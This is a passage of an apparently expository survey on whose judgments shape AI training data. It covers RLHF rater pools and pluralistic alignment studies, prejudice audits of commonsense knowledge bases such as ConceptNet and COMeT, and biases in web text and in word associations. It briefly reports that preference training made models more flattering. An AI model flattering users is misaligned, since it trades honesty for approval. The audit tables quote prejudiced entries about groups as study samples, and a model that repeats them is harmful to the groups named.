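The first row comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and the last from *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). The other two draw on *Decoding Alignment* (2025), in which Chalkidis reviewed public documents on six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba and found that later documents disclose much less. For example, Meta reported about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, but not how many people made them or who they were.

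OpenAI tested whether InstructGPT's reward model had merely learned a few individuals' tastes. The researchers trained it on four groups of raters and tested it on a fifth. It predicted the new group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups it had learned from. This suggests that the model can predict the choices of new raters from the same pool. But OpenAI had screened its raters partly by how well they agreed with the researchers, so the test doesn't show how well the model would predict anyone else's choices.

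The screening and instructions also make raters' nationality a poor guide to whose values their ratings express. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reproduces the list of protected classes given to InstructGPT's raters, which includes veteran status and genetic information, both familiar from American employment law. A rater in Southeast Asia who flagged an answer for denigrating a protected class was partly applying a standard from the instructions rather than their own.

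### Asking a wider range of people

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models and rate the answers, often on controversial subjects. Unlike most public preference data, PRISM links each rating to a detailed profile of the rater. The sample still leans towards white, Western and educated people, and everyone in it spoke English.

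The models' ranking depended on who rated them. One Mistral model rose seven places among participants from Africa, and a Llama model fell seven among those from Asia. But random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings, so some of these shifts are probably noise.

The researchers then simulated panels that each chose one model for everybody. Panels of 100 American men tended to pick models that suited other people less well than the models representative panels picked. Panels of 100 white Americans picked models that suited the population as a whole well, but suited people who weren't white less well. Even the most popular model was an American participant's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

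One remedy would be to give everyone a personal model. Two years later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of the participants to compare four models without knowing which was which. People preferred models trained on PRISM ratings to an ordinary model and to one given only a description of them. But training on a person's own ratings added little to training on everyone's. Perhaps people mostly want the same things from a chatbot, or perhaps a few dozen ratings per person were too few to learn from.

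For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 Americans and Germans to rate answers to prompts about gender, including how toxic and how emotionally aware each answer was. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. These percentages come from a statistical model of odds, so the differences are smaller than they sound. If half of White participants gave an answer a high rating, 44% higher odds would mean that about 59% of Black participants did.

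The researchers also trained separate models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on ratings from liberal, White and female raters scored 3.4 to 5 percentage points better on toxicity or emotional awareness than those trained on ratings from conservative, Black and male raters, respectively. How the researchers handled disagreement seemed to matter more, since keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote. Part of that advantage may come from having more data, because there were 5,475 individual ratings but only 1,761 answers to vote on.

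More diverse raters can't help if the answers they choose between are all much the same. In the example of the grieving user, a religious rater who sees four secular answers can only say which secular answer is best. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), 15,000 people in five countries chose between answers written to reflect different values. Their preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers also had 21 models answer the same prompts in English, and the values in those answers covered only 41% of people's preferences. When a model produced four answers in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

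Some ratings may not reflect a settled view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a rater who scored the same correct explanation 89 on one occasion and 15 on another. Researchers would need to ask the same people the same question twice before treating a gap between two groups as a difference in values.

### Written principles and feedback from models

Developers increasingly use models to compare answers. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles and a model uses them to produce or judge answers. Chalkidis describes a wider move towards model-generated data, although Anthropic still mentions workers who select preferred answers in its documents for Claude 4.

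Written principles have an advantage over a hidden panel because outsiders can read and criticise them. But someone still has to choose them. For Claude's early constitution, Anthropic decided to borrow from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and to ask for attention to non-Western perspectives. The model also has to interpret the principles. When instructed to prefer the less rude answer, it judges rudeness by what it learned from web text and earlier raters.

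The Collective Constitutional AI project instead drew its principles from public deliberation, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) explains. That gives more people a say in the wording, but the principles depend on who takes part.

Simulated raters don't solve the problem either. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o simulated each participant. The simulations recovered the overall ranking of the models, but they predicted individual choices much less accurately than people's own earlier choices did. The simulated users were also much more alike than the real ones.

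### Local opinion, a global average or a reasoned standard

Even a developer who could survey the whole world would have to decide whose answers a value label should match.

The case for using local opinion is strongest where norms vary by place. A kiss on the cheek is a polite greeting in some places and an intrusion in others, and someone asking how to greet a host needs to know the local custom. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends choosing raters who reflect the population a model will serve, and Santy and colleagues argue that language technology need not work the same way for everyone. But Zhang and colleagues found wide disagreement inside every country they studied, so a single national label would contradict the views of many of the people it is supposed to represent. Labels based on local opinion may also reflect a majority's contempt for a local minority.

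A global average gives everyone equal weight and keeps any one country's companies or crowdworkers from setting the standard. It is also useful when a model has no information about where a user lives, which is often the case. But an average may match nobody's view. If half of people call an action very good (2) and half call it very bad (−2), the mean is 0, or "okay".

Defenders of a reasoned standard point out that people can want things that are bad for them or unfair to others. In PRISM-X, for example, training on people's preferences made models more flattering, and people rewarded the flattery in short conversations. A standard with stated reasons could rule out flattery even if people liked it. One objection is that somebody must judge the reasons. Ali and colleagues warn that fixed principles can impose the values of a small group of developers, and they cite the philosopher Iason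 Gabriel's argument that the central task is to find a fair process for deciding whose values count.

A model can avoid giving everyone the same answer by presenting several reasonable views, adopting a perspective on request, or varying its answers in proportion to a population's opinions. Each option still requires someone to decide which views are reasonable, which perspectives to allow, or which population to copy.

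Whose answers a label should reflect depends partly on what the label is for. A lexicon meant to record how people in a country feel about mosques should match a representative survey of that country, even if the answers are hostile. A model advising a landlord on whether to rent to a Muslim family needs a different standard, because the survey would show only how common the hostility is.

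## Audits of commonsense knowledge bases

Contributors to commonsense knowledge bases are supposed to write down everyday facts, such as what a net is for, but some of them also supply attitudes. In ConceptNet, the most widely used of these collections, one entry links "lawyer" to "dishonest" in the same format as the entry that links "dog" to "tail".

### Volunteers, web pages and crowdworkers

ConceptNet grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, a website that began collecting statements from volunteers in 2000. *The Public Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge* (Singh, 2002) describes the contributors as thousands of "non-expert netizens", who typed in sentences such as "Birds often make nests out of grass". *Volunteers Created the Web* (2005) describes an early check in which judges classed about 47% of the statements as general truths and 16% as specific facts, leaving more than a third that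 were neither.

ConceptNet's developers turned the sentences into triples of two terms and a relation, such as (dog, HasA, tail), and later added other sources. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) reports that this version had more than 21 million links between terms, of which 18.1 million came from the online dictionary Wiktionary. The volunteers' share is small, but it matters more than its size suggests because dictionaries mostly supply synonyms and translations, while the volunteers and players of online fact-collecting games supplied many of the statements about what things are for and what people do.

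*GenericsKB* (Bhakthavatsalam, Anastasiades and Clark, 2020) collects general statements from text that people wrote for other purposes. It started from 1.7 billion sentences and used 27 rules to pick out general statements, such as those that begin with a bare plural ("Dogs are…"). About 3.1 million of the 3.4 million sentences it kept come from a 2001 crawl of .edu sites, which belong mostly to American colleges and universities. Crowdworkers judged whether 10,000 of the sentences were useful general truths, and a classifier trained on their answers scored the rest. The 775,000 highest-scoring sentences, plus about 246,000 short statements made from ConceptNet and two similar resources, form GenericsKB-Best.

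One of the rules drops any sentence that contains a negation, so a web author's claim that lawyers are dishonest could enter the collection, but another author's reply that they are not dishonest could not. The crowdworkers had instructions to reject subjective statements and statements about people, yet the finished collection includes "Chinese people are very reclusive group of people".

For *ATOMIC*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) asked about feelings directly. They showed Mechanical Turk workers about 24,000 short events, such as "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment", and asked what PersonX wanted, how PersonX and others would feel, and what would happen next. Up to three workers answered each question, each giving up to four answers. This produced 877,000 if-then statements, such as that after a compliment, PersonX feels good and PersonY feels flattered.

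| Knowledge base | An ordinary entry | An entry that carries a feeling |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet | A net is used for catching fish | A church is used for brainwashing |
| GenericsKB | Most trees add one new ring for each year of growth | Lawyers are registered menace to society |
| ATOMIC | To make someone's coffee, a person puts coffee in the filter | When a person calls the police, others feel worried |

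ATOMIC's workers also described the person who calls the police as "lawful" and "responsible". Someone who had seen a police visit end badly might have chosen other words. Sap and colleagues had other workers check the answers for 100 events, and these workers accepted 95% of the answers about PersonX's own feelings and 86% of those about other people's. This is good evidence that Mechanical Turk workers find the answers plausible, but people can accept "lawful" as a possible answer even if they would not have written it themselves. The label "PersonX" also doesn't identify the caller, so workers had to imagine one, and ATOMIC doesn't record whom they imagined.

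The records contain little information about the contributors either. Sap and colleagues report paying their workers more than $12 an hour, but not the workers' age, gender or ethnicity. Speer and colleagues list ConceptNet's sources without describing the volunteers. GenericsKB keeps the sentences around each statement, which can help a reader recognise a joke, but it doesn't record the author. *Volunteers Created the Web* treats web authors as volunteers who contribute common sense without intending to. They are a much larger group than Open Mind's contributors, but they never agreed that what they wrote was common sense.

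### How a few scores spread through a graph

Developers have also used ConceptNet to build emotion lexicons. Cambria, Speer and colleagues (2010), in *SenticNet*, wanted scores for phrases such as "lose temper" and "birthday party", which lists of single words leave out. One of their two methods gives starting values to a few key concepts, such as "good", and spreads the values along ConceptNet's links. If C is a table of the links between concepts, the spread is:

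1 + C + C²/2! + C³/3! + …

If every link has a weight of 1, a path of one link passes on the full value, a path of two links half, and a path of three links a sixth. Suppose "good" starts at 1. If one volunteer has linked "party" to "good" and another has linked "clown" to "party", "clown" receives 0.5 along this path, before any rescaling, although nobody has rated clowns. People who find clowns frightening can affect the score only if some of them wrote that down.

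The table adds up all the relations between two concepts and ignores their direction. It can therefore link an illness to the doctor who treats it in much the same way as to the germ that causes it. The other method combines ConceptNet with WordNet-Affect, a list of emotion words, and places concepts with similar links near one another.

Cambria and colleagues then combined four dimensions of emotion, each running from −3 to 3, into one score:

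score = (pleasantness + |attention| − |sensitivity| + aptitude) ÷ 9

The bars mean that the sign is ignored, so surprise, which is a negative value of attention, always raises the score. A concept with a pleasantness of 1, an attention of −2 and zeros elsewhere scores (1 + 2) ÷ 9, or about 0.33. The developers thus decided that surprise is positive, though Koreans and Americans differ somewhat on this.

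The first SenticNet scored more than 5,700 concepts. On 2,000 opinions from patients, it had a combined accuracy score of 67%, compared with 49% for SentiWordNet, an older lexicon. Its developers were applying it to comments on Britain's National Health Service, so associations that volunteers had typed into a website helped to measure British patients' satisfaction. *SenticNet 2* still drew on ConceptNet, and *SenticNet 3* covered 30,000 expressions. By 2020, Cambria, Li and colleagues had combined such a knowledge base with deep learning in *SenticNet 6*.

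### Counting polarised statements about 329 groups

In *Lawyers are Dishonest?* (2021), Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues carried out the first large audit of prejudice in commonsense knowledge bases. They listed 329 target groups, defined by origin, religion, gender or profession, and collected every ConceptNet triple that mentioned one, more than 100,000 in all. From GenericsKB-Best they took about 30,000 sentences whose main topic was one of the groups. They turned the triples into sentences, hid the name of the group, and scored the results with VADER, a sentiment tool based on a word list and some rules, and with a classifier for "regard", meaning whether a sentence makes a group look good or bad.

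For each group, they calculated an overgeneralization score:

score = polarised statements about the group ÷ all statements about the group × 100

They did this separately for negative statements, which they call prejudice, and positive ones, which they call favouritism. If a knowledge base has 200 statements about a group and 14 are negative, its prejudice score for that group is 7.

VADER labelled 4.5% of the ConceptNet triples and 36.5% of the GenericsKB sentences as positive or negative. The regard classifier gave similar figures, 3.4% and 38.6%. Some groups were described much more negatively than others. Statements about Muslims were often negative, statements about teachers were often positive, and many of both kinds were about psychologists.

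Statement length alone could produce much of the eightfold gap between the two knowledge bases, so the gap doesn't mean that web authors are eight times as prejudiced as volunteers. A triple has only a word or two besides the name of the group, which gives a sentiment tool few words to score. In an invented example where 3% of words are emotionally charged, a statement with two words besides the group's name has about a 6% chance of containing at least one charged word, and a statement with twelve has about a 31% chance (1 − 0.97¹²).

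The number of statements per group also varied widely. GenericsKB has about 90 sentences per group on average, with a standard deviation of about 490, because a few groups have thousands of sentences and others have almost none. A program that uses the collection will therefore have far more information about some groups than others. At least one group in GenericsKB had a negative regard score of 100%, but extreme scores are unreliable when a group has few sentences, since a group with a single sentence can only score 0% or 100%.

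### What the score measures

Mehrabi and colleagues treat a neutral set of statements as the ideal, so their score counts any charged statement, whether or not it is fair. Their examples of terms from negative statements about "female" include the prejudice "weaker sex" but also the disease "cervical cancer". For "British" they include "barking mad", "actual bodily harm" and "antisocial behaviour order", which seem to come from dictionary labels for British usage. ConceptNet has a relation for the context in which people use a word, and Wiktionary marks many words as British. If so, the audit counts some notes on British vocabulary as prejudice against the British.

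VADER's word scores come from crowdworkers' ratings, so the audit in effect used one crowd's emotional reactions to look for another crowd's prejudices. A word list also misses insults made of inoffensive words. In one ConceptNet triple, a priest can "guess that sex is fun", which a word list would probably count as favourable because of "fun".

To test the tools, the researchers asked three crowdworkers to label each of 1,000 statements from ConceptNet and more than 500 from GenericsKB as prejudiced, favourable or neutral. VADER agreed with these labels 83% of the time on ConceptNet but did much worse on prejudice. A tool can reach a high overall figure just by getting neutral statements right.

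| Tool and knowledge base | Share of prejudiced statements it found | Share of its negative labels that were right |
|---|---|---|
| VADER, ConceptNet | 26% | 53% |
| VADER, GenericsKB | 43% | 54% |
| Regard classifier, ConceptNet | 70% | 34% |
| Regard classifier, GenericsKB | 81% | 33% |

Missed statements and false flags can partly cancel out in a total. Suppose 30 of 1,000 statements are prejudiced, and a tool catches 26% of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 970. It would report about 27 prejudiced statements, close to the true number, but about 19 of those would be false flags. The 4.5% figure for ConceptNet could therefore be roughly right, too high or too low, and it is a poor guide to which triples to remove.

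The crowdworkers' labels aren't a reliable standard either. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was .38 on ConceptNet and .50 on GenericsKB.

Hiding the group's name was a sensible precaution. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Improving Commonsense Bias Classification by Mitigating the Influence of Demographic Terms*, trained a classifier on crowd labels from the audit. It labelled "Iraq causes war" neutral and "Sweden causes war" negative, while people labelled both negative. The classifier may have learned to associate Iraq with war. On statements about religion, its accuracy was 66.67% and its precision, averaged over the labels, was 44.44%. A classifier would get exactly these scores by giving every statement the same label if two-thirds of the statements had that label. Better automatic tools would need many more labelled examples, since only 384 of the 10,581 crowd labels concerned religion.

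Despite these faults, the audit leaves little doubt that the two knowledge bases contain prejudice, because anyone can read the entries, but it can't show whose prejudice it is. Negative statements about Muslims might come from a few hostile volunteers or from many people repeating what they had heard. Muslims may have been rare among the contributors, or they may have written about other things. An entry stating that a grandmother can "forward numerous annoying prayer emails" reads like a younger relative's complaint, but that is a guess about one volunteer. To find out, a researcher would need to link statements to the backgrounds of the people who wrote them.

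### From ConceptNet into COMeT

Knowledge bases have gaps, so developers trained models to fill them. COMeT is GPT, an early OpenAI language model, trained further to complete ConceptNet's triples. Given "net" and "UsedFor", it should produce an answer such as "catching fish". Mehrabi and colleagues gave it all 329 groups with each of 34 relations and kept the ten most likely answers to each pair, which produced about 112,000 statements. The statements included (muslim, Causes, terrorism), (mexican, Causes, poverty) and (policeman, Causes, death).

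VADER labelled an average of 37% of COMeT's statements about a group as polarised, compared with about 5% of ConceptNet's. COMeT may have exaggerated what it learned, but two other differences could also explain part of the gap. ConceptNet has no statements about what most groups cause, whereas COMeT was required to generate ten for each group, and many of the things people describe as having a cause are bad. COMeT had also learned from GPT's original training text before it was trained on any triples.

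The researchers also tested a short-story generator that its developers had built by training GPT-2 further on ConceptNet and ATOMIC. For some religions, up to 60% of its output was negative. The researchers did not compare it with GPT-2 before the extra training, so this result can't show that the knowledge bases were responsible.

Mehrabi and colleagues tested inheritance more directly by retraining COMeT without any ConceptNet triple that either tool had labelled positive or negative. Crowdworkers then judged whether about 1,000 statements from each version of the model were neutral towards the group and whether they were valid common sense.

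| Groups defined by | Neutral: original | Neutral: filtered | Valid: original | Valid: filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 55.7% | 60.2% | 41.0% | 30.1% |
| Religion | 43.5% | 51.8% | 55.5% | 45.4% |
| Gender | 56.4% | 58.9% | 63.9% | 60.3% |
| Profession | 57.0% | 62.2% | 72.7% | 73.0% |
| All groups | 55.8% | 60.5% | 55.8% | 49.9% |

Overall, filtering made COMeT's statements more neutral but less often valid. Validity fell for statements about origin, religion and gender, while statements about professions became more neutral without losing validity. The researchers don't explain the difference. One possibility is that ConceptNet has plenty of neutral material about what a nurse or a plumber does but less about what a Norwegian does, so removing charged triples left the model with little to learn from about nationalities.

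The automatic measures barely changed. The average share of neutral statements rose from 62.6% to 63.2% by sentiment and from 78.2% to 78.6% by regard, even though the researchers had used the same two tools to clean the training data. For religion, differences in sentiment between groups grew. If most of COMeT's polarised output had come from the triples the tools flagged, removing them should have had a much larger effect. The remaining polarised output probably came from triples the tools missed, GPT's original training text, or questions that tend to produce charged answers. Retraining again with the same number of triples removed at random would have helped separate the effect of removing charged material from the effect of having less material.

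### How far people agree on common sense

A commonsense knowledge base presents each statement as something everyone knows. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, tested that assumption with 4,407 statements from seven sources, two of which were collections made for AI. Each of the 2,046 Mechanical Turk workers rated 50 statements, saying whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would.

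The researchers combined the answers into a score. For "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 of 22 people agreed. They convert this into a consensus of 73%, which is the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed (86% − 14%). Of the same people, 21 correctly expected most others to agree, giving an awareness of 95%. The score is the geometric mean:

√(0.73 × 0.95) ≈ 0.83

Some statements did much worse, such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up", which only 12 of 21 people agreed with. Facts scored about 9 points higher than opinions on average, and statements about the physical world scored higher than statements about social life. So an entry about what nets catch is more likely to be common sense than one about how other people feel when someone calls the police, and it is the second kind that contains emotional associations.

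When the researchers split the raters into random halves, the statements' scores correlated at only .60. They present this as a sign of how much people vary, but noise also contributes, because each half had only about a dozen people per statement. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of .75 for scores from the full sample. The study doesn't show whether the disagreement is related to characteristics such as age or religion.

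Nguyen and colleagues put the same questions to 35 language models and treated a model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would do the same. The highest correlation between the resulting scores and people's was .43. The researchers compare this with the .60 correlation between halves of the human sample, but a model that matched people's true average scores exactly could reach about .87 (√.75), so the models fell further short than that comparison suggests. The result may not hold for newer models.

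### Asking Indians and Americans about weddings

Recording where each answer came from is one remedy for a knowledge base that treats common sense as universal. In *Toward an Atlas of Cultural Commonsense for Machine Reasoning*, Acharya, Talamadupula and Finlayson (2020) asked Indians and Americans questions adapted from ATOMIC, including what a person typically feels after an event. The questions covered six occasions that both countries mark: births, birthdays, coming of age, weddings, funerals and New Year.

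Americans said that weddings and funerals last a few hours, while Indians said that weddings last several days and funerals 13 days. After the bride and groom, Americans named the bride's mother as the most important person at a wedding, while Indians named the groom's mother. Indians also mentioned that a bride might need to get to know the groom's family, and perhaps the groom too. A program that has only the American answers could easily mistake an Indian bride's nervousness for doubt about the marriage, when she may just be nervous about moving in with strangers.

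The whole collection has 77 responses, with as few as five per occasion from each country, and Acharya and colleagues present it as a pilot. They report differences in customs but don't compare the feelings people described. "India" is also a very broad label for these participants. Seventeen people in the survey were native speakers of Tamil and only seven of Hindi, which has many times more speakers in India. A larger survey with the same imbalance would record mainly southern customs as Indian ones. Unlike users of ConceptNet and ATOMIC, later users could at least detect the problem, because each answer is stored with its country and the researchers also asked about language and religion.

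### What remains of these resources

Developers now mostly rely on language models for commonsense knowledge, such as the fact that nets catch fish. These models cover far more situations than any knowledge base, but the older knowledge bases still have some influence through tests. Researchers used ConceptNet to build CommonsenseQA, a widely used set of questions, and ATOMIC to build Social IQa, which asks about people's motives and reactions. A model can lose marks on such a test if its answer about how someone would feel differs from that of ATOMIC's workers. Nguyen and colleagues cite audits in which new annotators contradicted up to a quarter of the answers in commonsense tests. Like public lexicons, the knowledge bases are probably also in the web text that language models learn from, though they would be a tiny part of it.

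Commonsense knowledge bases remain useful to researchers because their contents are open to inspection. A developer who objects to the entry about churches and brainwashing can find and delete it. A language model that has learned the same association from thousands of web pages has no single entry to delete, and the developer first has to discover the association.

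## What models learn from the feelings in web text

A model that links churches with brainwashing learned the association from web pages, hardly any of which record who wrote them. Researchers have had to work from partial evidence about the authors themselves, their neighbourhoods, their dialects or the people who shared their links.

### Who writes the pages

Most training collections start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that the archive omits pages that require a login, including much of social media. The guide also cites two earlier papers for the claim that younger men wrote a disproportionate share of the text. That may be right, but the archive doesn't record writers' age or gender.

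Some web authors describe themselves. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected the "about" pages of 10.3 million English-language websites in Common Crawl. Three-quarters of the sites belonged to organisations, so a model may well learn the associations of "beautiful" from a shop's product descriptions. Most of the sites they could link to a country were American or British. The individuals most often had creative or media jobs. The researchers didn't try to measure race or gender, because few people state them on such pages.

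Governments also write some of the web text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies 118 million state media articles in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large public collections of training text.

OpenAI built GPT-2's training text from pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2016 survey in which 71% of Reddit users were men and 59% were aged 18 to 29. Those figures describe only the people who chose the links. In a public copy of the collection, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, and the BBC and the *Guardian* supplied the most. So the text is largely the work of British and American journalists, selected by a young, mostly male readership.

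| Text | What researchers observed | What they have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Websites with "about" pages | Job, interests and places the owner mentions | Gender, race, age |
| Pages linked from Reddit | Survey answers from Reddit users | Who wrote the linked pages |
| School newspapers | Census figures for the school's area | The students' own backgrounds |
| African American Language | Words and grammar in the text | Whether a speaker wrote it |

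The last row comes from *Data Caricatures*, in which Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 training collections for African American Language, their term for AAVE. In all but one collection, which holds educational text, a classifier found it in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents. Three speakers of the dialect then checked a sample from C4, a widely used collection. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those to which it gave more than 90%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

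Some of the remaining text came from song lyrics, and some from companies' social media accounts that imitated the dialect. A model could therefore learn a phrase's emotional associations partly from people who don't use it at home. Deas and colleagues also report that more than a quarter of these texts in C4 may be inappropriate for a model to produce, but that figure is uncertain because the three speakers hardly agreed on which texts were inappropriate (kappa = .19).

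### Which pages the filters keep

Developers throw away much of what a crawl collects. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish random web pages from a reference set of books, Wikipedia and Reddit-linked pages, and kept more of the pages that resembled the reference set. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter and ran it on articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores, but each effect was modest. Where the share of graduates was 17 percentage points higher, scores were about one point higher out of 100, and all the features together explained 14% of the variation between schools.

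Subject and style made a bigger difference. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. Using pronouns such as "I" and "you" lowered the score by about 5 points. This pronoun effect could affect emotional associations more than the gap between rich and poor areas does, because people usually use "I" when they write about their own feelings. A filter like this would leave a model with more reports of other people's grief and fewer first-hand accounts, though the study did not measure this.

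Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters on the websites in their study. When a filter based on Wikipedia removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, it removed 20% of those by people who called themselves "momma". When a program that detects English kept only its top-scoring 10%, it kept 29% of pages by people who called themselves "mummy". The results for mothers were therefore mixed, but those for Asia were more consistent. One language detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, partly because pages from Eastern Asia often mix English with another language. The study tested the filters one at a time, whereas developers usually apply several in a row.

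### How context turns into feeling

A model represents a word as a list of numbers called a vector. The vector starts out random, and training adjusts it to make the model better at predicting text. "Wasp" and "hornet" both appear near "sting", "pain" and "panic", so they receive similar adjustments and end up with similar vectors.

In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) sorted the word vectors of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, into 200 clusters. One centred on "horrible", "disgusting" and "terrible", and another on "incredible", "fantastic" and "amazing". But a third put "sadness" and "anxiety" together with "excitement". People write about great excitement and great anxiety in much the same sentences, so words that appear in similar contexts don't always name similar feelings.

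### Measuring an association

The standard test compares a word's vector with the vectors of words that people agree are pleasant or unpleasant:

association = mean similarity to pleasant words − mean similarity to unpleasant words

Suppose "wedding" has a similarity of 0.5 to "joy" and 0.4 to "gift", but 0.1 to "pain" and 0 to "filth". Its association is its average similarity to the pleasant words minus its average similarity to the unpleasant ones, or 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40, which is on the pleasant side.

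To compare two groups of words, researchers divide the difference between their averages by the standard deviation of all the words' scores. If "rose" scores 0.3, "lily" 0.2, "moth" −0.1 and "wasp" −0.2, flowers average 0.25 and insects −0.15. The standard deviation is about 0.24, so the effect size is 0.40 ÷ 0.24, or about 1.7. By convention, anything above 0.8 is large. Dividing every score by ten would not change the effect size, so a large value means the groups separate cleanly, but the associations themselves could still be weak.

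Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced this test in 2017. They modelled it on the implicit association test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair things such as flowers with pleasant words. Word vectors from web text reproduced the associations that psychologists had found in people, including ones about race, gender and age. In 2021, Toney-Wails and Caliskan adapted the method to score the valence of single words, and called their version ValNorm.

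Chatbots write text, so a newer test uses the probabilities of the words they might write next. Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, give a model the start of a sentence stating that "wedding" and another word are associated. They take the model's score for each pleasant and unpleasant word as the continuation and convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of a word = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all the listed words

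If the list contains only "joy", which scores 2, and "pain", which scores 1, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, and "wedding" has an association of 0.46.

Hodel and colleagues ran ten of the 2017 tests on GPT-2 and two Mistral models from 2023. Every result went in the same direction as in people. The models' associations also correlated at .67 to .71 with the ratings that Bellezza and colleagues' students gave to 399 words. Hodel and colleagues chose the wording of their sentence partly by checking which version matched people best on GPT-2, so the Mistral results are the fairer test.

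They also asked one Mistral model to rate the same words in writing, and its ratings correlated with its measured associations at .73. This is useful because critics had doubted that such tests predict what a model will write. But the tests may not predict how a model treats people. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, found that association scores and measures of fairness were not correlated across widely used models. A model might associate old age with unpleasant words and still label old people's posts as accurately as anyone else's.

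### How newer models compare with people's ratings

Fairly simple word vectors hold a lot of information about feelings. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) uses GloVe, an older method based on counts of which words appear together, to predict the ratings that Warriner and colleagues collected. The predictions correlated with people's ratings at .73 for valence, .67 for dominance and .58 for arousal. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) locates a direction inside a large language model that corresponds to valence. The positions of 44,728 words along this direction correlated at .71 with their NRC VAD ratings, and the correlation for arousal was again lower.

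The other approach is to ask models to rate words. Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, gave eight models, including GPT-4o, the questions from an earlier survey of people. One question was how stimulated or calm a word makes "you" feel. Researchers can treat a model's rating only as an estimate of what a human rater would say, whatever process produced it. The estimates were better for valence and arousal than for dominance or for how masculine or feminine a word seems.

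Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open models rate up to 107,083 words on 14 scales, five times each. They split each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + word + model + this model's reaction to this word + noise

The "word" part is what all the models share, and the "model" part is a habit such as rating everything high. The fourth part, a model's own reaction to particular words, accounted for 4.8% of the variance in valence, 22.6% in arousal and 34.0% in gender association. So these models, like people, mostly agree about which words are pleasant and disagree much more about which are exciting.

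Different companies' models agree on valence, but they could easily share a mistake about people because they learn from much the same web text. The models' average correlations with human ratings ranged from .48 to .67, but these averages cover all 14 scales, including taste and smell, and probably understate the match on valence.

### The first words that come to mind

Rating scales specify which feeling people should think about, while free association tasks let them write down whatever a word brings to mind. In the Small World of Words project, for example, online volunteers see a cue word and give the first three words they think of.

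Like crowdworkers, these volunteers are not a cross-section of the public. Of the about 22,000 participants in *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (Aeschbach, Mata and colleagues, 2026), 71% were women. Among those who gave their education, 65% had a higher education degree, compared with about a third of adults in Germany.

Vintar and Javoršek (2025), in *The truth is no diaper*, used the project's Slovenian data to compare people's associations with those of three models for 20 very positive and 20 very negative words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers overlapped with people's by 23%, Llama 3.3's by 18% and those of GaMS, a Slovenian model, by 14%. These figures are low, but two groups of people rarely overlap by more than 40%. For "mom", one volunteer wrote of a granny baking strudel and another wrote "sleepless". The models mostly gave near-synonyms.

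The models also responded to unpleasant words more negatively than people did. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's answers to the negative words had an average valence of .37, while the models' averages ran from .25 to .29. Vintar and Javoršek suggest this is because people often answer with an opposite, such as "life" for "death", and the models almost never did. The researchers also asked the models a different question from the one people answered, namely what each word reminded them of. The study used only 40 words, all chosen for being extreme, so the result may not hold for ordinary vocabulary.

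Models can turn a common association into a nearly universal one. If 30% of people answer "beauty" to "woman" and the rest give many different answers, a model that always gives the most likely word will produce "beauty" every time. Vintar and Javoršek cite an experiment by Lavorati and colleagues (2024) in which a Mistral model gave just over a third as many distinct answers to the English cues as people had. For "woman" it gave makeup, hair and fashion, and for "man" it gave job, career and computer.

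Some shared associations are too weak to notice in a single answer. Guilbeault and Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, compared the gender associations of about 100,000 words and phrases in 12 language models with people's judgments of how abstract those terms are. In all 12 models, more abstract terms had more masculine associations. The average correlation between masculinity and concreteness was only −.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. Yet in existing free association data, both people and models gave more masculine answers to abstract cues, even though nobody had mentioned gender. The researchers connect this with the stereotype of men as rational and women as emotional.

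### Training the same model on different text

To find out whether a model learned an association from a particular group of authors, researchers need to keep the model the same and change the text.

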